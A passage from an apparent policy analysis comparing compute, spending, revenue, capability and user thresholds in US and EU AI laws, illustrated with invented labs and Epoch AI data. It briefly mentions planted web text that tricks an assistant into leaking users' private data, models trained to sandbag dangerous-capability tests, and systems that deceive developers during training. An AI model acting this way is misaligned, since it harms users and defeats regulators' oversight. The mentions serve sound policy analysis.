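The bill may also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new ones with little human involvement. The reported changes do not concern the revenue and spending tiers. If Congress does not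 pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

### A classified threshold

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release, an idea it had not explored since President Trump returned to office.

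The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to determine the level at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and protects secret government networks, determines that level after consulting other officials.

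This threshold depends on a model's capability in one field, regardless of its training compute or the company's revenue. A developer cannot tell from public information whether it is covered, so the threshold lacks one of the main advantages of a fixed one. The developer can, however, ask the government whether a model under development would qualify.

The order describes a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Designating a model therefore imposes no duties on a developer that stays out of the framework, even if the model is well above the classified level.

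Officials had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the process and the framework. Because the process is classified, outsiders have little chance to check how the NSA director decides what is covered. Separately, CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, added pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

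On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government issued a compulsory export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive named the models, so it did not need a general definition of a frontier model.

### ChatGPT and other AI assistants

A company can also take on extra duties because many people use its AI service. ChatGPT, for example, was designated as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act in August 2026, and the usual four months for compliance end in December. The designation applies to the service regardless of the compute behind OpenAI's models, so if OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with a much smaller one, the service would keep these duties as long as enough people used it.

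The Digital Markets Act covers search engines and "virtual assistants", but has no separate category for AI models or chatbots. It defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests or questions by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. An AI assistant that books a restaurant table fits this definition more easily than one that only answers questions. The Commission would have to decide which kind of service an AI assistant was before applying the user thresholds.

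In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. The designation included the AI-generated answers in Google's search results but not Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant. The authority said it would keep Gemini's exclusion under review.

Tests based on market share are harder to apply to AI assistants. Suppose, with invented figures, that people ask chatbots 80 million questions a day, 60 million of them to one company's assistant, and type another 400 million into search engines. The company has 75 percent of a market for chatbots, but 12.5 percent of a market that includes search. Germany presumes dominance at 40 percent, so whether the presumption applied would depend on whether the authority thought search engines were a substitute for chatbots, much as Alcoa's market share depended on whether Judge Hand counted scrap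 aluminium.

### Three developers under every test

Suppose there are three AI developers, with the following invented figures.

- Commercial Lab used 5 × 10^26 operations to train its best model. It had $20 billion of revenue last year and has spent $40 billion on AI in the last 36 months. Its chatbot searches the web and has 60 million monthly users in the EU.
- Research Lab used 2 × 10^26 operations. It has spent $2 billion in the last 36 months and has no revenue. It offers its model to the public free of charge, and 3 million people in the EU use it each month.
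- Open Lab used 8 × 10^24 operations, but an efficient training method has made its model nearly as capable as the leaders' models. It has had $30 million of revenue and $300 million of AI spending in the last 36 months. It publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), so that anyone can download and run it. It also runs the model for 12,000 registered business users in the EU.

The table treats the FRONTIER Act as if it were already law, and all the state laws as if they were in force.

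| Law, bill or order | Test | Commercial Lab | Research Lab | Open Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; Commission may designate others | Presumed | Presumed | Possible |
| California, New York, Illinois: frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same states: large | Also over $500 million revenue in previous calendar year | Yes | No | No |
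| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act: large | Also over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | Also over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Yes | No | No |
| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Cyber capability at a classified level | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
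| EU Digital Services Act, highest class | At least 45 million monthly EU users | Yes | No | No |

Commercial Lab far exceeds every public threshold, so it would have the heaviest duties under any of these laws even if legislators doubled the thresholds for FLOP, revenue and spending. The choice of test matters much more for the other two.

Research Lab has spent twice the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but it is not in the tier because it has no revenue. Spending $20 billion would not change that. If it then sold $51 million of services, it would enter the tier on the first day of the next month. It could also enter the tier without selling anything if a company with enough revenue controlled it and counted as its affiliate.

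Research Lab would have even fewer duties if it didn't release its model. In the United States, developers must report on a new model only when they release it, and the states require summaries of internal risks only from large developers. Research Lab would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. In Europe, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market, according to the notes in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. A lab could therefore train one of the most capable models in the world and use it privately for some time with few duties under these laws.

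Open Lab's compute is less than a tenth of the American threshold, so neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would apply to it. Its model might still reach the classified cyber level in the executive order, but Open Lab could decline to take part.

The European result depends on how capable Open Lab's model is. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Open Lab used 80 times that amount, so it has at least some of the ordinary duties. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but lose the exemptions if the model presents systemic risk. If Open Lab's model matched the most advanced ones, it would belong in the systemic-risk class despite its low compute. Whether "nearly as capable" is enough is debatable, but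 the Commission could settle the matter by designating the model. The 12,000 business users would create a presumption about the model's reach, and the Commission would then weigh its benchmark results and the other criteria.

Designation could come too late to prevent some of the harm. Once Open Lab has published the weights, it cannot recall other people's copies or add safeguards to them. The Commission would need to examine the model before its release, but with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would have no warning of the model.

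## Model or developer: the dispute over what to measure in AI

In the last comparison, two of the invented developers escape most American duties, Open Lab because it used too little compute and Research Lab because it has no revenue. Whether either result is a mistake depends on what the law should measure, which specialists dispute.

Much of their argument goes back to SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto, quotes Newsom asking whether a threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations, or whether officials should evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

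### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a measure partly because developers can estimate it before training starts. Large training runs cost millions of dollars each, so companies plan them carefully. A regulator can therefore require a developer to guard a model against theft while it is still in training. Test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release, by which time a thief may already have a copy.

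The figure is also easy to calculate, and a company that rents out computing power can check it without seeing the model's design or data. For a given design and training method, a developer that avoids the law by cutting compute below a threshold gets a less capable model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes much the same case, though not independently, because Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers. It adds that regulators can compare compute across different chips and software, but cannot easily compare the quality of data or algorithms.

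None of this shows that a model with more compute is more dangerous. Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually goes with greater capability, and greater capability usually goes with greater risk. Each step is an imperfect relationship. Suppose, as an invented example, that each has a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, and that compute is connected to risk only through these steps. In a simple linear model the correlations multiply, so the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. This drop helps explain why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

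They conclude that a compute threshold should mostly trigger duties to notify the government and test the model. It may also trigger a few precautions, if the developer can drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. The test results should then determine what else the developer must do. Similarly, American environmental officials carry out a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level.

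Transformer describes how this might have worked in 2024. Legislators would set a threshold above the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the previous year, and below what its successor was likely to need. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities. If they found none, legislators could raise the threshold.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a question before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1 outperformed other leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training run was not much larger than GPT-4's. It also performed better when it used more computing power while answering, which a threshold on training compute does not include. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in the same fields,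 although it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reply that training compute still matters, because a model with more of it tends to do better for any fixed amount of computing power used in answering. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, but they were giving their own views, in comments on an early version of a report for Newsom. Their reply is only a partial answer, because a developer can give a small model more time to work on a question than a rival gives a large one, and training compute may then rank the two wrongly. Transformer suggests also covering models that perform as well as those above the threshold, which is close to what the EU's AI Act does.

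Newer training methods have also made the total harder to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the first large run, partly because later stages used so little compute. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers thought that later stages took 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute. These stages can also improve a model out of proportion to the compute they use. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the gain can equal a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a model that used 2 × 10^25 operations in its first run could perform like one that used between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler propose allowing for such gains when choosing the threshold, and testing the improved model.

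Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder questions. Legislators would have to decide whether a failed run counts, and whether to include compute used to generate training data. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a small model below the threshold if its developer trained it with a better method designed by a model above the threshold. If two states answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one and not the other.

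### Spending by the developer

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose deciding which developers to cover by the size of their AI work. Their sample statute applies to any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say legislators could count spending on compute instead.

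Their main reason is that some of the danger comes from how a developer behaves. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own, or it might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. An official who examined only the company's models would find neither problem, and could also miss a risk that comes from two models together. If one model can carry out complicated plans but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker one has that knowledge, a company that holds both may be more dangerous than separate tests would suggest.

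Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banking. Once a drug leaves the factory, its maker's later conduct does not usually make it riskier, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The United States regulates drugs product by product but supervises many financial firms as institutions. They think an AI developer is more like a bank, because the safety of its models depends on continuous monitoring.

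Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify how large a change makes a model new. Under the proposal, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in any of its models. It might also have to report sooner if it made a decision likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially.

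These are good arguments for company-wide duties but weaker arguments for using spending to decide which companies have them. A law could instead cover every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and require it to protect its secrets and vet its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves think this design could be a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53, enacted less than three months after their paper, comes close to it because some of its duties cover how a large developer uses its models internally.

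Spending has some advantages as a threshold. Companies budget for it in advance, and the list of the biggest spenders probably changes more slowly than the list of the best models. Legislators without technical training can understand it. It covers money spent on better training methods as well as on longer training runs.

The sample statute still leaves room for argument about which research counts. Research counts only if its intended or foreseeable aim is a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at about the human level or above. A company developing a model for drug discovery might say it had no such aim, and an official would have to decide whether to believe it.

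A company might also divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that tricks like this would be obvious in such a small industry.

They take more seriously the objection that the biggest spenders will no longer be the only companies to worry about if dangerous capabilities spread to models that are cheap to build. They answer that the biggest spenders will still pose distinctive risks, such as highly autonomous systems that deceive their developers during training, so a law aimed at these companies will still be necessary. They admit that they do not have a very good answer on how to regulate everyone else. Open Lab, which spent $300 million in three years, would fall well outside their sample statute.

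### Revenue and start-ups

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, wants legislators to measure revenue instead. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) sets out its case. Guido Appenzeller is an investing partner at the firm, and Matt Perault is its head of AI policy. The firm profits when the start-ups it invests in succeed, and a high revenue threshold would spare many of them the cost of complying. Appenzeller says in the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that he hears about these companies' regulatory problems in board meetings, so he knows something about the burden as well as having a financial interest in reducing it.

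He describes companies of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background, that spend much of their investors' money on computing power. Some small teams raise more than $100 million, so a threshold based on compute or training cost may classify them as large developers. Writing a single impact report would slow such a team down considerably, whereas a company that has reached substantial revenue can hire lawyers.

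Appenzeller and Perault also argue that it is often impossible to say what a model cost. In one example, a developer spends $10 million refining a model that another developer spent $40 million to prepare. A regulator could put the refined model's cost at $10 million or $50 million. If the original model was free to download, the developer refining it may not know how much the original cost.

The problem is worse with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek made one of its models by training a version of Llama, Meta's freely available model, on reasoning examples generated with another DeepSeek model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind it, at both companies, cost closer to $1 billion.

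Compute has the same problem. DeepSeek used about a million examples and a model with 70 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, the run took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9, or about 4 × 10^20 operations. That is less than 1/200,000 of the American threshold.

Legislators can avoid the puzzle by counting only the computing power each developer used itself, which seems to be how California's definition works. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test also avoids it, because a company that spends $10 million refining a model is counted as having spent only that amount on it. But under either test, someone who makes a cheap copy of an expensive model may not be covered.

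A high spending threshold would also protect most of the companies that Appenzeller describes. A team that has raised $100 million cannot spend $1 billion in a year. Even training a frontier model might not bring a company up to that level. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting enough chips for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. Appenzeller and Perault think that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, which would bring the total to as much as about $700 million. Sparing start-ups is therefore a reason to set a high threshold, but not a reason to base it on revenue rather than AI spending.

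Revenue is a poor test when a company trains a powerful model before selling anything, as Research Lab did, because someone could still steal the model. Andreessen Horowitz argues that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development, so that anyone who misuses a model is liable, whatever the size of their company. This makes sense for fraud, since the fraudster's conduct causes the harm, but it works less well for a defect that arises in training, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's users can seldom detect or correct such a defect, and may be its victims.

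The revenue figures that Appenzeller and Perault suggest are also very high. They mention a bill in Congress with a cutoff of $550 billion and a Texas proposal with one of $100 billion. Even the lower figure would exempt Commercial Lab, although a company with $20 billion of revenue is clearly not a start-up.

Andreessen Horowitz thinks that even California's $500 million revenue threshold is low enough to catch some start-ups. It gives the example of a company that reached a "run rate" of $500 million a year after about 15 months and would, it says, be in the same class as Google and Meta. This overstates the law's reach, because a run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, whereas California counts actual revenue from the previous calendar year. The law also applies only to companies that develop frontier models.

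Revenue is more useful for deciding how much a law should require of a company that another test already covers, which is how the three state laws use it. Arnold and Bernardo suggest further ways to lighten the burden on small companies. Legislators could exempt some outright, or require only reports from them while larger ones also run tests. A regulator could release a model from some duties if, after months of use, it had not contributed materially to the risk in question.

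### Capability and reach

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts thresholds into four kinds.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training |
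| Cost | Training compute | As an estimate, before training |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software weaknesses | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues would choose what to measure based on the law's purpose. Legislators who want to protect small businesses should look at headcount or revenue. Those who want to prevent the misuse of a dangerous capability should test for that capability, and those who fear widespread disruption should measure how widely people use the model. Legislators should then check that the figure is available in time, that people agree on how to measure it, and that outsiders can verify it. A law may fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them, and the report cites an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

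The report finds general developer thresholds undesirable on the whole. DeepSeek was a small company when it built a very influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. A threshold based on the size of the whole business may also cover a large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. This last criticism applies more to revenue thresholds than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed threshold of $1 billion in AI spending. A retailer with $100 billion in sales that spends $20 million on AI research would exceed any likely revenue threshold but fall far short of theirs. A small developer like DeepSeek could fall below both.

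Bommasani and colleagues also advise against using compute alone. Image models need very different amounts of compute from text models, and compute does not show how widely people will use a model. If legislators do use compute, the report recommends making it an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler do. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Among those who discussed compute thresholds, some called them necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but all accepted that the thresholds have significant flaws.

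According to the report, tests of risk and measures of impact are more promising for safety laws because they are closer to the harm, but it is unclear which tests are reliable enough for a law to use. Pistillo and colleagues explain that a model may score well because the answers were in its training data, and that small changes in the wording of a question can change its score. They also note that it is much harder to prove that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. Developers could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities if a good score would bring extra duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer would have a reason not to investigate its models at all.

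The two sides also disagree about whether evaluations or compute are easier for outsiders to verify. Bommasani and colleagues think other testers may be able to reproduce an evaluation, while verifying compute may require monitoring a developer's computers. Pistillo and colleagues think evaluations are harder to verify, because different methods can give different results and developers are reluctant to give testers full access. Both views could be right for different tests, since an outsider can easily repeat a fixed set of questions but not weeks of work by experts trying to make a model misbehave.

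Cost is another reason to test only some models. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and that a thorough test costs $200,000. Testing every model would cost $200 million. If a compute threshold picked out 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones, testing those would cost $4 million. Testing the rest would cost another $196 million and find one more dangerous model. That would be worth the money if the model could help someone start an epidemic, but not if the worst it could do was help someone write convincing spam.

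Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute to decide which models a developer tests for capability, and the test results to decide what the developer must do next. The White House's executive order of June 2026 relies on capability alone. Because the government runs the tests itself, it does not need the industry to agree on a standard.

Reach has a more limited use because the number of users is known only after a model is released. If people can download the model and run it themselves, the developer may never know the number. A chatbot with a thousand users cannot disrupt the economy by breaking down, so a regulator concerned about that harm can usually wait until the chatbot becomes popular. Waiting is riskier when the concern is weapons, because someone who wants to build one needs only one copy of a model.

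### Where the danger lies

People on different sides of this debate often have different harms in mind. One is that someone downloads a capable model and uses it to design a weapon. That danger lies in the model and would remain even if its developer had gone out of business, so capability is the natural thing to measure, with compute as an early warning. Another is that an employee sells a secret training method to a foreign government. Here the danger lies in the organisation, and its spending roughly indicates how much it has worth stealing.

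In a third kind of accident, hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on the same AI assistant, and an attacker plants text on websites that tricks the assistant into revealing users' private information. The danger comes from the assistant's place in the economy, so the damage could be great even if the assistant is not especially capable, just as CrowdStrike's faulty update did not need to be sophisticated. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a similar example to argue for regulating companies, but their spending threshold does not measure how many people rely on a company's products.

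Those who favour measuring a developer's spending and those who favour measuring a model's training compute also disagree about how AI will develop. As long as the most dangerous models come from companies that spend heavily on very large training runs, the two measures will pick out much the same companies. If capable models become cheap to develop, both measures will miss some of them. If companies find ways to improve models without larger training runs but still spend billions on research, spending will be the better measure.

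The choice between model and developer partly resembles the one American judges faced with the oil trusts. Standard Oil's owners could decide where one company ended and the next began, and an AI developer can to some extent do the same with its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to look past those boundaries to the business as a whole, as the Supreme Court did in 1911. The comparison has limits, because a model is more than a division on paper, and anyone with a copy can use it without its developer.

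Looking at the whole company also does not reveal its position in a market. The Chicago grain warehouses were powerful because farmers and shippers had to use them, and the warehouse owners' spending would not have shown that. The nearest equivalent of that dependence in AI is the number of businesses that would struggle to operate if a given model became unavailable. None of the three state laws uses that number to decide which developers it covers.

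## Do thresholds pick out the right firms?

Bommasani and colleagues describe a useful threshold as a compromise between the property that deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. One way to test a threshold is to pick a date, list the firms or models above it, and count how many of them had the property and how many below it did too.

### Compute and capability on one day

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates the training compute of many models and scores their general capability on an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. For comparison, the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126. The table lists some models released by the end of January 2026, a month after California's law took effect. An asterisk marks an estimate that Epoch calls speculative.

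| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26* | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25* | 150 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25* | 145 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |

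The American threshold covers GPT-4.5, the weakest model in the table, but not GPT-5, the strongest. The European threshold covers both, but not Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the ranking of the top four or five models is unreliable, but GPT-4.5's whole range is below the ranges of the two Chinese models.

Epoch has no compute estimate for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the highest-scoring models of that month. If both used more than 10^26 operations, the American threshold did better than the table suggests. A law may also designate the developer rather than each model. If Epoch's figures are right, GPT-4.5 would make OpenAI a frontier developer in California, regardless of how much compute it used for GPT-5. But if GPT-5 fell below the threshold, OpenAI would not have to publish the report on it that the law requires for each new frontier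 model.

OpenAI trained each new generation of GPT with roughly a hundred times more compute than the last until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to reasoning training, which comes after the first large training run. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer could spend $20 million on the first run and $2 million on reasoning training to match the performance that previously took a $200 million first run. OpenAI probably lacked the time and data to apply this much reasoning training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Josh You, an Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

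Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so the reversal may have been temporary. Epoch's figures also cover only the final training run. OpenAI's estimated spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than GPT-4.5 did.

DeepSeek published the figures needed to estimate the training compute of its V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. V3 scored 133 on Epoch's index. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, five months older, scored 129 with more than eleven times the compute. Anyone can check V3's number of parameters, because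 DeepSeek published the weights, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's report for the number of tokens.

### How much of the link survives

The case for compute rests on a large sample of models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, to its training compute, release period and developer. With release period and developer held constant, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent.

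They then broke down the scores of the best models in the first and last periods. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best in the first period, and 88 percent of that of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The rest came from improvements that all developers shared, each developer's own methods, and peculiarities of the model. In that period, then, developers reached the highest scores through bigger training runs.

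Further down, compute predicted scores less well. It explained 32 percent of the differences in score across all 809 models. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, the ones a legal threshold has to separate, ten times the compute multiplied the odds by only 1.6.

Two features of the study increase the share of progress it attributes to compute. First, it left out reasoning models because its data did not include the compute they use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten excluded models, compute remained the largest factor in progress at the frontier, but its contribution was smaller. Second, they put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 operations, ten times Epoch's figure in the table, but this makes little difference. With Epoch's figure and the study's own coefficient, extra compute would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 points by which the best score rose on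 the study's logarithmic scale.

The next table gives a sense of how far other factors can move a model relative to a compute threshold.

| Source of the difference | Difference in compute for similar performance |
|---|---|
| Reasoning training | About 10 times (less pre-training, Epoch's rough estimate) |
| Methods shared across the industry, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5 times |
| Efficient and inefficient models, after allowing for developer and release period | 41 times |
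| Distillation of an early language model, BERT | About 33 times, counting only the small model's run |

These factors overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate their effect. Still, the European and American thresholds differ only tenfold, so an efficient model just under the lower one can plausibly match an inefficient model above the higher one.

### Distillation and longer answers

A joint article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI gives BERT as an example of distillation. A small version, trained on the original model's outputs, kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities using 3 percent of its training compute. The example is old, but Meta made its smaller Llama 4 models in much the same way, from a larger model called Behemoth.

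Distillation does little harm to a law that designates developers when one company trains both the large model and the small one, because the large model already brings the company under the law. The law can miss a company that distils somebody else's model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude in a distillation campaign. None of the compute used to develop Claude would appear in MiniMax's total.

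New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, covered models distilled from a covered model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, note that California's law has no such clause, and New York has since adopted California's definitions. The clause would have been hard to apply anyway, because a company that trains a model on a rival's outputs has good reason to hide it.

Developers and customers can also get better results from a model by using more compute when it answers. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 37 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10^13 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Writing a hundred drafts of 10,000 tokens each and picking the best takes a thousand times as much. That is still less than a hundred-millionth of the European threshold, so even a small organisation can afford it for a problem it cares about.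 The extra compute does not change the model's training total.

How much this can replace training is uncertain. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a model that reasons for longer or tries repeatedly might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. The model trained with 10^24 operations would fall below both the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the threshold in the state laws, but these figures are illustrative, not measured.

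The joint article by Google DeepMind and Epoch writers compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model they think OpenAI probably based it on. On a test of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77 percent and GPT-4o scored 48 percent. The writers estimate that o1's additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used in GPT-4o's first training run. Part of the gain came from the time o1 spent on each question, so the comparison does not show how much came from the additional training. A model can also do more when software lets it run code and search the web.

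Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between serving users and doing research and training. Research had taken a larger share in 2024. At most part of this shift reflects models getting more of their capability outside training, because doubling the number of people who use a chatbot doubles the compute needed to answer them without improving the answers.

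### What outsiders can check

Researchers can test a compute threshold only if they know how much compute developers used, and for the leading models they mostly don't. Epoch's data, which run to May 2026, contain no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Regulators may ask developers for the figure, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) they have no independent technical way to verify the answer.

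The highest of three estimates for GPT-4.5 is about 60 times the lowest. An older list from Epoch AI puts the model at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which would leave it outside California's law. Epoch's later figure of 3.8 × 10^26 would bring it under the law, and Mertens and colleagues used a still higher figure.

The same list has 33 models that Epoch estimated to be above 10^25 and mentions another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is reasonable for a rough count, but these estimates cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that it does.

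The 10^25 threshold seems to err mostly by including too many models. Many on Epoch's list, such as the original GPT-4, Mistral Large and Inflection-2, were far behind the leaders by 2026, and the list also includes a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company. A provider can at least argue that such a model does not belong in the EU's higher class. The 10^26 threshold seems to err mostly by leaving out companies that should be covered, and a company below it does not have to justify being left out.

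The models that both thresholds miss mostly follow close behind the leaders. According to Epoch, the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A compute threshold will usually give a legislature early warning of a new capability, because the capability tends to appear first in a model well above the threshold. But within months the threshold will miss some models that have the capability, so it won't secure safeguards on all of them.

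Neither threshold addresses specialised models well. The 2023 US executive order set a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI sets one at 10^24, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note. California's definition covers only models trained on broad data for general use, so it would exclude a model built solely to design viruses, however much compute was used to train it.

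### Research spending

Spending on AI research would have ranked OpenAI's two years correctly, since it rose while the final training run shrank. Denain and Wu also show why the final run is a poor measure of a company's whole effort: in 2024 it took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing. The share was about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, though both figures have wide margins of error.

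A spending threshold would miss companies like these two. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. Salaries and other costs would have to be several times those amounts to bring either company near the $1 billion a year in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute. Yet Z.ai's GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, scored 145 on Epoch's index, five points below GPT-5. A company can skip much of the expensive experimentation once a leader has shown what works. A spending threshold, at least one as high as $1 billion, is therefore also more likely to miss firms it should cover than to include firms it shouldn't. The second error should be rare, because few companies would spend that much on advanced AI without producing something worth a regulator's attention.

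### Revenue and the calendar

The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, which can be badly out of date for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's reported annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion in early 2025 to about $9 billion at the end of that year, or from about $83 million a month to about $750 million.

Its revenue for the whole of 2025 must have been much lower than its run rate at the end of the year. If monthly revenue grew at a constant rate from January to December, it rose by about 22 percent a month and totalled about $3.8 billion.

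Suppose a law like California's had already applied and Anthropic had revenue of less than $500 million in 2024, which is plausible because its run rate had only just reached $1 billion. On the constant-growth path, its 2025 revenue passed $500 million in May, and by October it was earning more than that each month. It would still have had only the lighter duties until 1 January 2026, when it would first have counted as a large developer. A monthly test of revenue over the latest twelve months, as in the FRONTIER Act, would have covered it by the start of June at the latest.

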